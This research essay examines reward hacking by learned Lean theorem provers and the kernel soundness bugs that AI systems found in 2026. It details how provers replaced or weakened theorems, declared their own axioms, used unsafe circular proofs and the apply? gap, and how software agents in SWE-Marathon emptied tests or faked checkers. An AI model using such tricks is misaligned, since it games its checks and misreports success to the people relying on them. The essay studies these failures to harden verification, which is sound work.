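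GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, gave the miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without access to Lean, and both identified the `apply?` line as a gap. They also rejected a different DeepSeek proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they could not follow its tactics. Zhu found further mistakes in their comments on the first proof. The test covered only a few proofs and used 2025 models, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

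*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports at least three affected proofs, including the miniF2F solution and the two PutnamBench solutions that DeepSeek had printed. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one solution, which would lower the validation result from 222 of 244 problems to 221, or from 91.0% to 90.6%. The more prominent figure, 88.9%, was for the test half, where nobody reported an invalid proof.

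The claim of 62 solved PutnamBench problems was more doubtful, because it depended on the small model's 13 extra proofs. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Ren and colleagues themselves reported that the small model exploited the bug. Later accounts give the large model's PutnamBench score as 47 instead of 49, although that correction may be unrelated to `apply?`.

DeepSeek could have avoided the problem by updating Lean. It was still using the testing environment of its previous prover, with Lean 4.9.0, which was nearly a year old. Zhu found that the problem had already disappeared in version 4.13.0, as a side effect of a change that let the frontend continue after the universe error. The theorem then entered the environment and the warning appeared. A variant with a different second mistake still worked in the release current in May 2025, and Lean's developers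 fixed it in version 4.20.0.

### An audit of every accepted proof

The small model's use of `apply?` still affected results after people moved to newer versions of Lean. Bodla Krishna Vamshi and Haizhao Yang's *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* tests the released model on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15.0, without further training, and compares two ways of spending a fixed number of attempts on each problem.

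Plain sampling generates as many independent proofs as the budget allows. The alternative is a tree search, in which the model proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language and then writes complete Lean proofs that follow them. The search runs for four rounds. Each round picks one promising point in the tree, adds four possible next steps, and generates S proofs for each, for a total of 4 × 4 × S attempts over the whole search. A budget of 32 means S = 2, and a budget of 128 means S = 8. Each step's score is the share of its proofs that Lean accepts, plus up to 1 from a language model that judges how promising the step is. Later rounds favour high-scoring parts of the tree.

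The harness counted a proof as successful if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. The scan misses `apply?`, because a proof that uses it need not contain the word `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang therefore listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled, and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that records a missing proof. They removed 4 proofs from plain sampling and 11 from the tree search at a budget of 32, and 8 and 19 at a budget of 128. These numbers are large for this model, which Ren and colleagues had credited with only 9 to 11 PutnamBench problems at 32 attempts, depending on the mode.

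Vamshi and Yang report the counts only to show that evaluations need an audit of this kind, and they explicitly do not attribute the counts to the tree search. The search could plausibly encourage cheating, because a step for which the `apply?` trick works gets a high score and the search then spends more attempts nearby.

That caution is justified because both methods use the same fixed model, so the model cannot have learned the trick from the search. The search also changes the model's input by adding a list of proposed steps absent from plain sampling, which alone might make `apply?` more common. The counts are also small. If each removed proof were equally likely to come from either method, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 11 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 19 about 5% of the time. A fairer test would run the same search with and without the axiom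 check in the reward.

### Would an axiom check have caught the bug?

Vamshi and Yang's audit caught these proofs by checking their axioms. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* explains that the theorem in DeepSeek's proofs never reached the kernel. If so, it has no axioms to list. Rute wrote on 1 May 2025 that even `#print axioms`, the command that lists a theorem's axioms, would have shown nothing suspicious.

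The two papers describe different versions of Lean. Morrison showed the difference by running the same false theorem on both versions through an automatic grader that Rob Lewis had written for students' Lean homework. On Lean 4.15.0, which Vamshi and Yang used, the grader reported that the proof contained `sorry`. On Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, it reported that the submission did not contain the theorem.

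An axiom check therefore catches the invalid proofs on the newer version. On the older one, the result depends on how the check works. If the harness only searches Lean's output for `sorryAx`, the file passes, because the word never appears. If the harness first looks up the theorem by name and treats a missing theorem as a failure, the file fails on both versions. Morrison considered this the responsibility of anyone who builds an AI pipeline or a homework grader, since a file could also redefine the word `theorem` so that it does nothing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists the `apply?` bug among the problems that comparator, Lean's tool for judging untrusted proofs, does not solve, but that seems mistaken because comparator requires the submission to contain the target theorem.

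### A sudden rise in LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate

Meituan's developers encountered reward hacking while they were still training LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model with 560 billion parameters that they published in March 2026. Near step 80 of reinforcement learning, its pass rate surged. The model had found ways to make Lean report success without proving the theorem it had been given, and the developers sorted these into nine patterns. The kinds of cheating that they and their paper describe include the following:

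- The model replaces the theorem with a different one and proves that.
- It changes the theorem's conditions. An added assumption, for example, can make a hard theorem trivial.
- It declares an axiom of its own and cites it in the proof.
- It leaves the wording of the theorem alone but changes the code around it, so that Lean compiles it in a special context.
- It writes a circular proof and marks it `unsafe`, which exempts it from the rule against endless recursion.

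Most of these exploits are failures of the harness. Lean correctly checks the altered theorem, or derives the original theorem from the new axiom, and the harness then credits a theorem that the kernel never verified. Some changes to the surrounding code are better grouped with redefined names and notation, like the file in which `1 + 0 = 0` was a statement about multiplication.

A prover can exploit a bad axiom that it didn't write. Rute recalled that Graph2Tac, a prover for Rocq, had earlier used an axiom of False that Rute's team had neglected to check for.

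The training harness sorted submissions into those that failed, those that compiled but contained `sorry`, and those that passed. The cheats above were dangerous because they could pass. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a second check, which uses a small parser the developers wrote. The parser converts the original statement and the submitted file into syntax trees, which record the code's structure without its spacing, and the check then compares the trees strictly. If the submission has a different conclusion, for instance, the trees do not match.

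Identical trees can still have different meanings if the file redefines a symbol. The check therefore also has to reject suspicious code elsewhere in the file, and whoever writes the check has to anticipate what such code might look like.

After adding the new check, the developers restarted training from step 80. This was safer than continuing from the latest version of the model, which had already learned from the cheats that the old reward encouraged. The finished prover scored well without the cheats, solving 97.1% of miniF2F-test with 72 attempts per problem and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220.

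Meituan's developers could notice the exploit more easily than DeepSeek's, because their pass rate surged, which gave them a good reason to read some of the proofs. DeepSeek's small model used its trick on a limited set of problems, and the resulting improvement was small enough to look like real progress.

### Proofs that rely on the compiler

GasStationManager found a less clear-cut case while checking published miniF2F solutions with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with a reference file. Eleven solutions from Kimina-Prover, another learned prover, used the `native_decide` tactic, which makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler.

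GasStationManager looked at one of the 11 proofs with the help of o3 and found that it used `native_decide` to count the elements of a small set. This seems harmless, and nothing suggests that Kimina-Prover had found a compiler bug. But if the benchmark permits only the usual three axioms, the harness should have rejected all 11 proofs, even if every calculation was correct. Developers who allow `native_decide` during training also reward their prover for exploiting any compiler bug it finds.

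### Restating the question as the answer

Most benchmarks write the correct answer into the theorem, so the prover only has to prove it. In a more realistic test, the prover also has to find the answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, explain how this can go wrong. Suppose the task is to find all real numbers x with x² = 4. The prover has to name a set and prove that it is the set of solutions. If it names {x | x² = 4}, all it has to prove is

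{x | x² = 4} = {x | x² = 4}.

Lean accepts this immediately, and the prover earns its reward without solving anything.

Lin and colleagues say that this shortcut causes reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but they do not measure how often it happens because they designed their training to prevent it. The DeepSeek and LongCat cases are therefore stronger evidence of what trained provers have done.

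The formal statement is at fault because it does not require the answer to be explicit. Adding another condition on the set would not help. Since {x | x² = 4} and {−2, 2} are the same set, they satisfy the same conditions in Lean's logic. The harness therefore has to check how the prover wrote the answer.

One remedy is to compare the answer with a reference answer, but this only works if somebody already knows the answer. Lin and colleagues instead give the prover candidate answers from another model. The prover may propose a new answer only if every candidate is an integer or a finite decimal. The new answer must also be an integer or a finite decimal, so it cannot restate the question. But this also prevents the prover from proposing new answers to problems that call for a formula or a set, even if all the candidates are wrong.

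Their reward also uses faulty statements. A proof earns 1 if it works for one answer and 2 if it works for two or more different answers. If the original problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the translation into Lean must be wrong. In one example, the problem is to find how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal version required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6.

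Across the main test and further experiments, the method flagged 225 formal statements, or 6.1% of the total. Two AI judges both rated 187 of them unfaithful to the original problem. Both rated another 17 faithful, but reversed all 17 ratings when told that Lean had accepted two answers. Lin and colleagues also had to protect the reward itself from hacking by making sure that 2 and 2.00 did not count as different answers. Otherwise, the prover could have earned the higher reward by writing the same number twice.

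### Whether any case reached the kernel

None of these provers made the kernel accept an invalid proof. In each case the kernel either received nothing or gave the right verdict on what it received:

| Case | What the kernel received | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's proofs on Lean 4.9.0 | Nothing | Success the kernel never approved |
| The `apply?` proofs on Lean 4.15.0 | A valid proof that depends on `sorryAx` | Success the kernel never approved |
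| LongCat's own axioms | A valid proof from the new axiom | Success the kernel never approved |
| LongCat's altered theorems | A valid proof of a different theorem | Success the kernel never approved |
| LongCat's circular proofs | A definition that ordinary theorems may not use | Success the kernel never approved |
| LongCat's changes to surrounding code | A valid proof of a statement that may no longer mean what it appears to | Redefined names or notation |
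| Kimina-Prover's use of `native_decide` | A valid proof that depends on a compiled calculation | Reliance on the compiler, with no known bug |
| A question restated as its answer | A valid proof of a trivial equation | Misrendered statement |

The methods that uncovered these cases would probably have missed a kernel exploit. Vamshi and Yang looked for forbidden axioms, and Meituan's second check tests for changes to the theorem. Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture showed that a bad proof can get past Lean's own kernel. A proof that exploits a kernel bug can leave the theorem unchanged and list only the usual axioms. To find one, developers would have to run a prover's accepted proofs through an independent checker that does not have the same bug.

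## Kernel bugs found by AI systems that were asked to look

Nobody asked DeepSeek's or Meituan's provers to cheat. Other people have deliberately told a model to break a kernel, to see whether it can. Success shows that the model can find a soundness gap and turn it into a proof of False, but not whether it would use such a gap if nobody had asked it to.

### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, one of the two people VulnCheck credits with the guard-checker bugs fixed in Rocq 9.2.0, had Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for proofs of False. In about 72 hours, with some tips from experts, the model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

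These numbers do not rank the checkers by safety. The count for Lean's kernel was zero because the model missed the flaw behind the Collatz "disproof" when it searched in March. That flaw was present in every release before July's version 4.32.2 and made it possible to prove False.

Rocq also has more components that can contain bugs. About half of the 49 fixed bugs in Coq's public list were in its guard checker and fast evaluators, and Lean's kernel has no guard checker, virtual machine or native compiler. The list also makes new bugs easier to find because it describes where earlier ones were. The bug counts could support a ranking of the checkers only if the model had searched each one equally hard, with equally good tips. Even then, a difference between two bugs and one, as for nanoda and lean4lean, would mean little.

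Stérin also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes came across an exploitable bug and called it harmless. The model was less reliable at seeing what an attacker could do with a flaw than at finding the flaw. The counts are best read as minimums, since they would not include a flaw that the model dismissed and no person re-examined. Developers who close a bug report just because a model sees no danger in it may leave an exploitable bug unfixed.

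### July: a leftover variable and a disguised Prop

Four months later Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

Hulin's bug concerned free variables. To check the body of a function that takes a proof `h` of P, the kernel replaces `h` with a free variable, a placeholder that counts as a proof of P. This is harmless as long as the finished term is still a function that takes a proof of P. A finished declaration must not contain any placeholders, because a leftover placeholder of type False would count as a proof of False. Lean's kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, which are constants whose values the kernel checks once and never unfolds. Version 4.32.1 added the missing check.

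An attacker could exploit the bug only by running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a metaprogram already has more direct ways to make the system accept bad proofs, so the bug gave attackers no new ability. Comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof in a separate process, was not vulnerable.

After the Collatz "disproof" appeared on 25 July, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura's postmortem of 1 August lists six fixes from this search. All six bugs could be reached only through a metaprogram, and nanoda caught all of them.

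In its notes on version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) grades each of the six fixes and classes only three as fixes for definite soundness bugs. One of these bugs was in the module system, which controls what one file can access from another. Another was a name clash. The kernel's auxiliary types for nested inductive types have `_nested` in their names, and the kernel had not stopped users from giving their own declarations such names. Neither bug affected comparator.

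The remaining soundness bug concerned universe levels. Every type in Lean has a level, and the lowest, level 0, is Prop, the universe of statements. A level can also be an expression with variables, and some expressions that do not look like 0 simplify to 0. Lean's kernel failed to detect some of these, so it could treat a statement as an ordinary type and allow data to be extracted from its proofs, which is normally banned.

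Of the other three fixes, one added more checks against free variables and may have closed a soundness gap. Another affected only declarations marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which ordinary theorems cannot rely on. The third made the kernel simplify levels more thoroughly when it handles inductive types, and was not a soundness fix.

This grading makes nanoda's perfect score less impressive. Lean's own kernel, run in a separate process, will also reject any bad proof that does not survive export. Of the three definite soundness bugs, only the one in universe levels required a second kernel to catch it.

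### August: three routes to False

Selsam reported three more soundness bugs in August, this time found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean's developers released the fixes in version 4.33.1 on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem, on the "kernel soundness bug hunt", three days later. The notes on version 4.34.0 from Lean (2026) describe all three bugs. Triggering each one required a deliberately constructed input that ordinary Lean source code would not produce.

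The strangest of these bugs came from storing correct results. Testing definitional equality is slow, so the kernel stores the comparisons that have succeeded. It used to store them as groups of equal terms. Once it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, all three were in one group, and it would accept a as equal to c without further checking. That result is correct, but Lean's comparison procedure is incomplete and might have rejected it without the stored group. The kernel could therefore give different results for the same comparison, depending on what it had compared before.

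A crafted input used this to make the kernel build a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed. For the natural numbers, the correct rule is

rec(z, s, n + 1) = s(n, rec(z, s, n)).

Suppose the rule left out the second argument and gave s(n) instead. The term s(n) is well typed, but it is a function that still takes an argument, whereas the recursor's type is the type of that function's result. The kernel would then treat a term of one type as a term of another, which an attacker can use to prove False.

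The kernel did not detect this because it never rechecked the recursors it generated. It now rechecks them and also checks that each computation rule gives a result of the expected type. The Lean Language Reference explains that checking only whether the right-hand side has some type would not be enough, because s(n) would pass. The developers also replaced the groups with a plain record of the pairs the kernel had compared.

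A reviewer who looked only at the stored answers would have found nothing false and could easily have called the design harmless, as Opus 4.6 did with some of the bugs it found. An OpenAI agent turned the issue into two distinct exploits. nanoda rejected both exploits, as did lean-inductive-models, Breitner's tool for building inductive types from a few basic ones.

Another of the August bugs was in how the kernel checks whether a term is a statement. The kernel infers the term's type, reduces it, and checks whether the result is Prop. Sometimes the reduction gets stuck before it reaches a universe. The kernel should then reject the term as malformed, but it treated the term as not being a statement and carried on. Like the overlooked universe levels, this made it possible to extract data from a proof.

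nanoda accepted the bogus proof as well. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. They also had to fix it twice in their own kernel, because the code for inductive types contained a separate copy of the faulty test. OpenAI's models wrote an exploit for this bug too, which is now one of Lean's tests.

The last of the three was the overflowing reference count in Lean's runtime. The runtime now freezes an object when its count overflows, a method borrowed from the programming language Koka. A frozen object may occupy memory longer than necessary, but the runtime can no longer free it while the kernel is still using it.

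The table lists the seven soundness bugs other than the one behind the Collatz "disproof". "Survives export" means that Lean's own kernel would still accept the bad proof after reading it from a file in a separate process.

| What the kernel or runtime failed to check | Fixed in | What an attacker needed | Survives export? | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in opaque declarations | 4.32.1 | A metaprogram in the kernel's process | No | Not needed |
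| A condition in the module system | 4.33.0 | A metaprogram | No | nanoda caught it |
| User names that clash with the kernel's own | 4.33.0 | A metaprogram | No | nanoda caught it |
| Universe levels that can simplify to Prop | 4.33.0 | A metaprogram | Yes | nanoda caught it |
| Agreement between a recursor's type and its rule | 4.33.1 | A constructed input | Probably | nanoda and lean-inductive-models caught it |
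| Whether a stuck type is a universe at all | 4.33.1 | A constructed input | Yes | nanoda missed it; lean4lean probably catches it |
| Overflow of the reference count | 4.33.1 | A constructed input and 18 GB of memory | Probably | nanoda was unaffected |

The fifth and seventh rows include "probably" because Lean's notes describe all three August bugs as a danger to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but do not mention comparator. The stuck-type bug must still be exploitable after export, because nanoda reads exported files and accepted the proof.

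Judging by these bugs, no single independent checker is enough. nanoda missed the stuck type, while lean4lean shared the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" and runs on the runtime whose reference count overflowed. The stuck type also shows that two programmers can make the same mistake even when they write separate kernels.

### Had anyone asked the models to look?

Max, the more pessimistic party to the bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its reported bugs deliberately. Some might have turned up while a model was hacking its reward. If so, they would be evidence that models are inclined to exploit kernel bugs as well as able to find them, which would be far more worrying.

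The published accounts suggest that the search for bugs was deliberate. De Moura describes Selsam's July work as help for Lean's developers, and the 4.34.0 notes attribute the August bugs to "AI adversarial testing". Neither account explains how OpenAI's models first came across each flaw, so Max's suspicion could still be right, but nothing published supports it.

Even as evidence of ability, these results, like the Collatz "disproof", reflect the combined work of people and models. Stérin's model, for instance, had expert tips. None of the accounts shows what a model could achieve without someone who understood why a soundness gap mattered and knew where to report it.

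### The pace of discovery

Reports of kernel bugs used to be rare. Nobody reported one in Lean 3 during its release history. Coq's list of 49 fixed bugs runs from version 8.0 in 2004 to version 8.20 in 2024, an average of about two and a half a year. If each of Stérin's seven proofs used a different bug, his model found as many in three days as Coq's list averages in nearly three years.

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August 2026, counting Kumar's, the one in the module system and the one in the runtime. AI helped find all eight. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls AI agents "very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software", including the kernel.

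Part of the rise comes from changes in what people report. Hulin's bug needed a malicious metaprogram inside the kernel's own process, where such a program could do worse things anyway. A few years ago a developer might have dismissed it. Max and Thomas ask proof-assistant projects to fix soundness bugs as they come in instead of "turning them away as uninteresting", which suggests that some reports were turned away. The definition of a serious bug also differs between Coq's list and Lean's release notes, so the ratio between the two rates is only rough.

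But the bugs that survived export would have been serious in any year, so a change in standards cannot explain them. Some of the bugs were also old, so careless new code cannot account for them all. The flaw behind the Collatz "disproof" had been in Lean 4 from the start, and one of Rocq's guard-checker bugs was probably as old as the guard checker itself. The low rates of earlier years are therefore at least partly due to how little anyone had searched.

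The same caution applies to systems that AI has examined less. Paulson, a long-time defender of Isabelle's design, says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that "a new and monstrous bug" could turn up there tomorrow.

### More bugs left, or fewer?

Each repair leaves one fewer bug, unless it introduces another. But finding many bugs also suggests that there were more to begin with. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how these two effects combine.

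Suppose someone thinks a kernel most likely has no bugs, and considers each higher number 20% less likely than the one before. On average they expect 4 bugs. A search then finds each bug with probability one half, independently of the others. If it finds k bugs, Bayes' rule gives

expected number of bugs left = (k + 1) × 2/3.

If the search finds no bugs, the developers should expect 0.7 to remain. If it finds eight, they should expect six to remain, which is more than they expected before the search. The kernel is still safer than it was, because they should now think it started with about 14 bugs, but everyone has good reason to trust it less than they did before the search.

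If the search is thorough enough to find each bug with probability 95%, however, the expected number left after eight discoveries is only about 0.4. None of the 2026 searches before August came close to finding every bug. In March, Stérin's search missed the phantom-parameter bug. The search in late July seems to have missed the three August bugs, since Lean's developers advised everyone on version 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade. These searches used different models, so a single detection rate can't be calculated from the misses.

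A better measure would be how much the findings of two teams overlap when they independently search the same version of a kernel. The less their findings overlap, the more undiscovered bugs probably remain. Hulin and Kumar found different bugs within days of each other, but two discoveries are far too few for an estimate. Later searchers also could not rediscover bugs that the developers had already fixed.

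The developers are meanwhile changing the kernel they would be measuring. The new check on recursors can stop a whole family of mistakes from becoming exploits, including mistakes nobody has found. But Arthur Adjedj is reworking the kernel, and new code can contain new bugs. Breitner reviews the changes and ports them to con-leche, a kernel with a proof of consistency, to make sure they do not introduce new bugs.

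Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a search can show a kernel is unsound by finding one accepted proof of False, but it cannot show that no such proof exists. There are infinitely many candidates, so a finite number of failed attempts can't rule them all out, however clever the model making the attempts.

They support this with a theorem about any search program that tests candidate exploits for a limited time and then gives up. Across all possible software, such a program will wrongly report "no exploit found" for infinitely many unsafe pieces. When it does report an exploit, it is always correct. If it missed only finitely many unsafe pieces of software, the program and a table of those misses could together decide whether any software was safe. Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out.

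The theorem is about a method that must work for all software, whereas Lean's kernel is one program, and Kang and Kim accept that someone may prove a particular program safe. They also treat assurance as all or nothing, so a thousand failed searches provide no more of it than one. But the number of failed searches matters to a developer deciding whether to rely on a kernel. If strong models search an unchanged kernel for months and find nothing, a soundness gap becomes less likely, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

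## Does reward for acceptance lead a prover to kernel bugs?

The people who found kernel bugs with AI in 2026 told their models to look for them. A learned prover in training gets no such instruction, only a reward whenever the checker accepts. The argument that this reward is enough to lead it to a kernel bug has five premises:

1. The kernel has a soundness gap.
2. The prover can reach the gap with the kind of output that the harness accepts.
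3. The prover produces an exploit, either by chance or because it already knows how to find one.
4. The reward makes the exploit more common.
5. Nobody notices until the exploit has done damage.

The core of this argument is that a prover that explores enough will find any weakness in its checker and exploit it if that earns more reward. GasStationManager made this point in May 2025, days after readers found the invalid proofs in DeepSeek's paper. The conclusion needs all five premises, and some have much better support than others.

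### A gap within reach

Lean's kernel had gaps until recently. Every prover that trained on Lean 4 before late July 2026 trained against a kernel with the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". Rute had objected to GasStationManager that bugs are not inevitable, since the trusted code can be small and heavily inspected. The Collatz bug weakened that objection. But Rute also suggested verifying the kernel formally, and de Moura announced in October that Lean 4.35.0 comes with a kernel that has a proof of consistency. The remaining risk is mostly in the compiler and runtime.

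A training harness benefits from a kernel fix only if its developers install the new version. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that Lean and its library change so fast that a benchmark can stop compiling within months, so people keep the version that still works. DeepSeek's copy of Lean was nearly a year old. The experiments in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, a paper from August 2026, used Lean 4.15.0, which has the publicly documented Collatz bug.

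Whether a prover can reach such a gap depends on what the harness lets it submit. An ordinary Lean file could not trigger any of the eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer, so a harness that accepted only ordinary files would have prevented the prover from reaching them.

De Moura argues against restricting metaprograms because an attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly. This is a good reason to make the kernel safe on its own, but it is a weaker argument against a restriction in a training harness, because a prover that can only submit text cannot write compiled files unless the text runs code. An AI agent with a terminal can write them directly. A filter that enforces the restriction could also have bugs, since it has to recognise every way of running code in a Lean file.

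If the harness does allow metaprograms, a kernel bug is seldom the easiest way to cheat, because metaprograms allow blunter tricks, as The Lean Language Reference notes. A prover that finds a blunt trick once in 10,000 attempts and a kernel exploit once in a million will find the blunt trick first about 99 times in 100, and the reward will start to reinforce that trick. This may be why none of the known cases of cheating by trained provers exploited a kernel bug. As developers block the easier methods, however, kernel bugs make up more of the methods that remain.

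### Finding an exploit by chance

Let p be the chance that a single attempt contains a working exploit. If attempts are independent, the chance that N attempts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

With p at one in a million and N at ten million, one should expect ten exploits, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. Ten million attempts is a lot but not absurd. DeepSeek's prover made 8,192 attempts per iteration of reinforcement learning, so it would reach ten million after about 1,220 iterations. The result is very sensitive to p:

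| Chance per attempt | 60,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 6% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody has measured p for a kernel bug. It was evidently high enough for the `apply?` trick, because the trick needed only two slips that the model was prone to make. If the model had made each slip independently in one attempt in a thousand, it would have made both in one attempt in a million.

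The Collatz exploit needed far more. It had to run a metaprogram, define a nested type with a phantom parameter, and put exactly the right kind of ill-typed term in that parameter. Suppose an exploit takes ten separate choices, and the prover makes each one independently in 1 of 100 attempts. Then the probability p that an attempt contains the exploit is 10⁻²⁰, and ten million attempts have about a one in ten trillion chance of producing it. Training also cannot build up to such an exploit gradually, because the checker rejects a half-finished exploit and the prover gets no reward.

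Some bugs would be much easier to find by chance, such as a mistake in a kernel's built-in arithmetic that makes particular calculations come out wrong. A prover that tries to settle thousands of statements by calculation is in effect testing that arithmetic. If one of those calculations wrongly comes out true, the prover earns its reward without writing anything unusual. A prover could therefore realistically find a bug in fast evaluation by chance, though it is unlikely to find one like the Collatz bug that way.

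### Looking for an exploit on purpose

A capable model can learn about kernel bugs from its training data instead of finding them by chance. The postmortems, bug reports and regression tests for Lean's kernel bugs are public, and training data drawn from recent web pages may include them. If the model's harness runs an old version of Lean, a published exploit may still work.

Finding a new bug takes longer. Even with three days and expert tips, Stérin's model found none in Lean's official kernel. A prover that writes one file per attempt cannot run experiments along the way, but an agent with a terminal and several hours can. For such an agent, p is the chance that it tries to cheat multiplied by the chance that the attempt works.

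Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for software tasks in *SWE-Marathon*. They gave AI agents 20 large jobs, such as writing a C compiler in Rust, with time limits of two to ten hours, and scored the results with hidden tests. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each job five times, for 1,300 runs. A language model then rated the record of each run for suspicion from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had taken some step towards an exploit, and a score of at least 0.85 meant that it had submitted work that deliberately bypassed the tests.

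The agents took such a step in 13.8% of the runs and submitted a bypass in 10.2%. None of the 132 bypasses earned a reward. One agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, and pass at least 3,000 tests. After about 25 steps, it concluded that the honest work was infeasible and wrote a build script that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. Another agent did a lot of honest work on a WebAssembly interpreter before it wrote a fake validity checker that rejected an input whenever it detected that the test expected a rejection.

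Models submitted bypasses at such different rates that a single figure for how often AI cheats would be meaningless. GPT-5.5 submitted one in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 in none of its 100 runs.

Some agents in these runs attacked the verifier when the honest job looked too hard, although nobody had asked them to cheat. A prover facing a theorem it cannot prove is in much the same position. But the agents mostly targeted test files, build scripts and stored answers, which correspond to a proof checker's harness rather than its kernel. Their shortcuts also used only 5% to 45% of the tokens of an honest run on the same job, whereas finding a new kernel bug would probably take more tokens than most honest proofs.

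The zero success rate does not generalize well. Before release, Desai and colleagues had used AI agents to search the tasks for loopholes and had closed 12 exploits. Their audit also could not catch cheating that left no trace. Even at face value, no successes in 132 tries is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. If a proof-writing agent tried to cheat in 10% of its attempts, one success per 100,000 cheating attempts would be enough to produce the one-in-a-million rate calculated above.

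### What a lone success is worth

Once an exploit has earned a reward, training makes it more likely. How much more depends on the method. According to Tan, DeepSeek's provers have used GRPO-style rewards since version 1.5. If k of the G attempts at a problem succeed, the GRPO formula gives each success a grade, or advantage, of

√((G − k) / k).

For a group of 16 attempts this gives:

| Accepted proofs out of 16 | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
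|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.9 |

If an exploit is the only attempt that passes on a problem, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, nearly four times what an honest proof gets on a problem where half the attempts succeed. If four honest proofs also passed, each of the five would get only 1.5. The formula therefore gives exploits the largest advantage on the hardest problems, where no honest proofs pass.

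The strength of this push depends partly on the training method the developer chooses. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives the lone success an advantage of 0.94, about twice that of a success in an evenly split group. In expert iteration, the exploit is only one of many accepted proofs in the training data.

One success may also change the model very little. Suppose that each rewarded exploit doubles the chance of the next one, starting from one in a million. The prover needs a million attempts on average to find the first exploit, half a million for the second, a quarter of a million for the third, and so on. After 14 exploits and about two million attempts, the chance per attempt has passed 1%. About half of those attempts come before the first exploit and very few come between the last ones, so a training curve would show a long flat stretch and then a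 sudden rise. This assumes that training on other problems does not undo the gains between exploits, but it well might when exploits are half a million attempts apart.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) presents evidence that reward can lead a model to take a shortcut and that a better check can eliminate this behavior. The tasks ask a model to find a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A weak verifier checks only that the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the trains. A stricter verifier also tests the answer on a logically equivalent version of the task, where such a list fails. In controlled training runs, the weak verifier led models to make lists, and the strict one eliminated this behavior. The experiment supports the claim that reward strengthens a hack, but because listing trains is an obvious shortcut, it provides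 little evidence about whether a prover would find a hidden one.

### How quickly hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking begins, across 325 training runs with more than 19 million attempts. They used GRPO to train two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems, and deliberately left a loophole in the reward. In one version, the model could write its own test function, so it could earn full reward for wrong code by writing a test that passed anything. In the other, the prompt showed some example tests, and the model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

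Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and could take much longer than models that hacked less. Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached onset at different times. In the version with visible examples, honest mistakes that happened to pass were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over.

More attempts per problem could also make hacking start earlier, and so could training on the easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that putting easy problems first has this effect because it groups the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. This explanation fits the advantage formula. Rewarding a hack on one problem also made hacks more likely on others, and some problems had a much stronger influence than the rest.

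Going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem roughly doubles the expected push towards a rare hack. The group is four times as likely to contain a hack, but a lone success has only about half as much influence on the update, because its advantage rises from 3.9 to 7.9 while GRPO averages the update over four times as many attempts.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few low-compute runs and predicts onset in others, with an error of 11.3% for the median onset. They then used it to order the training problems, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings.

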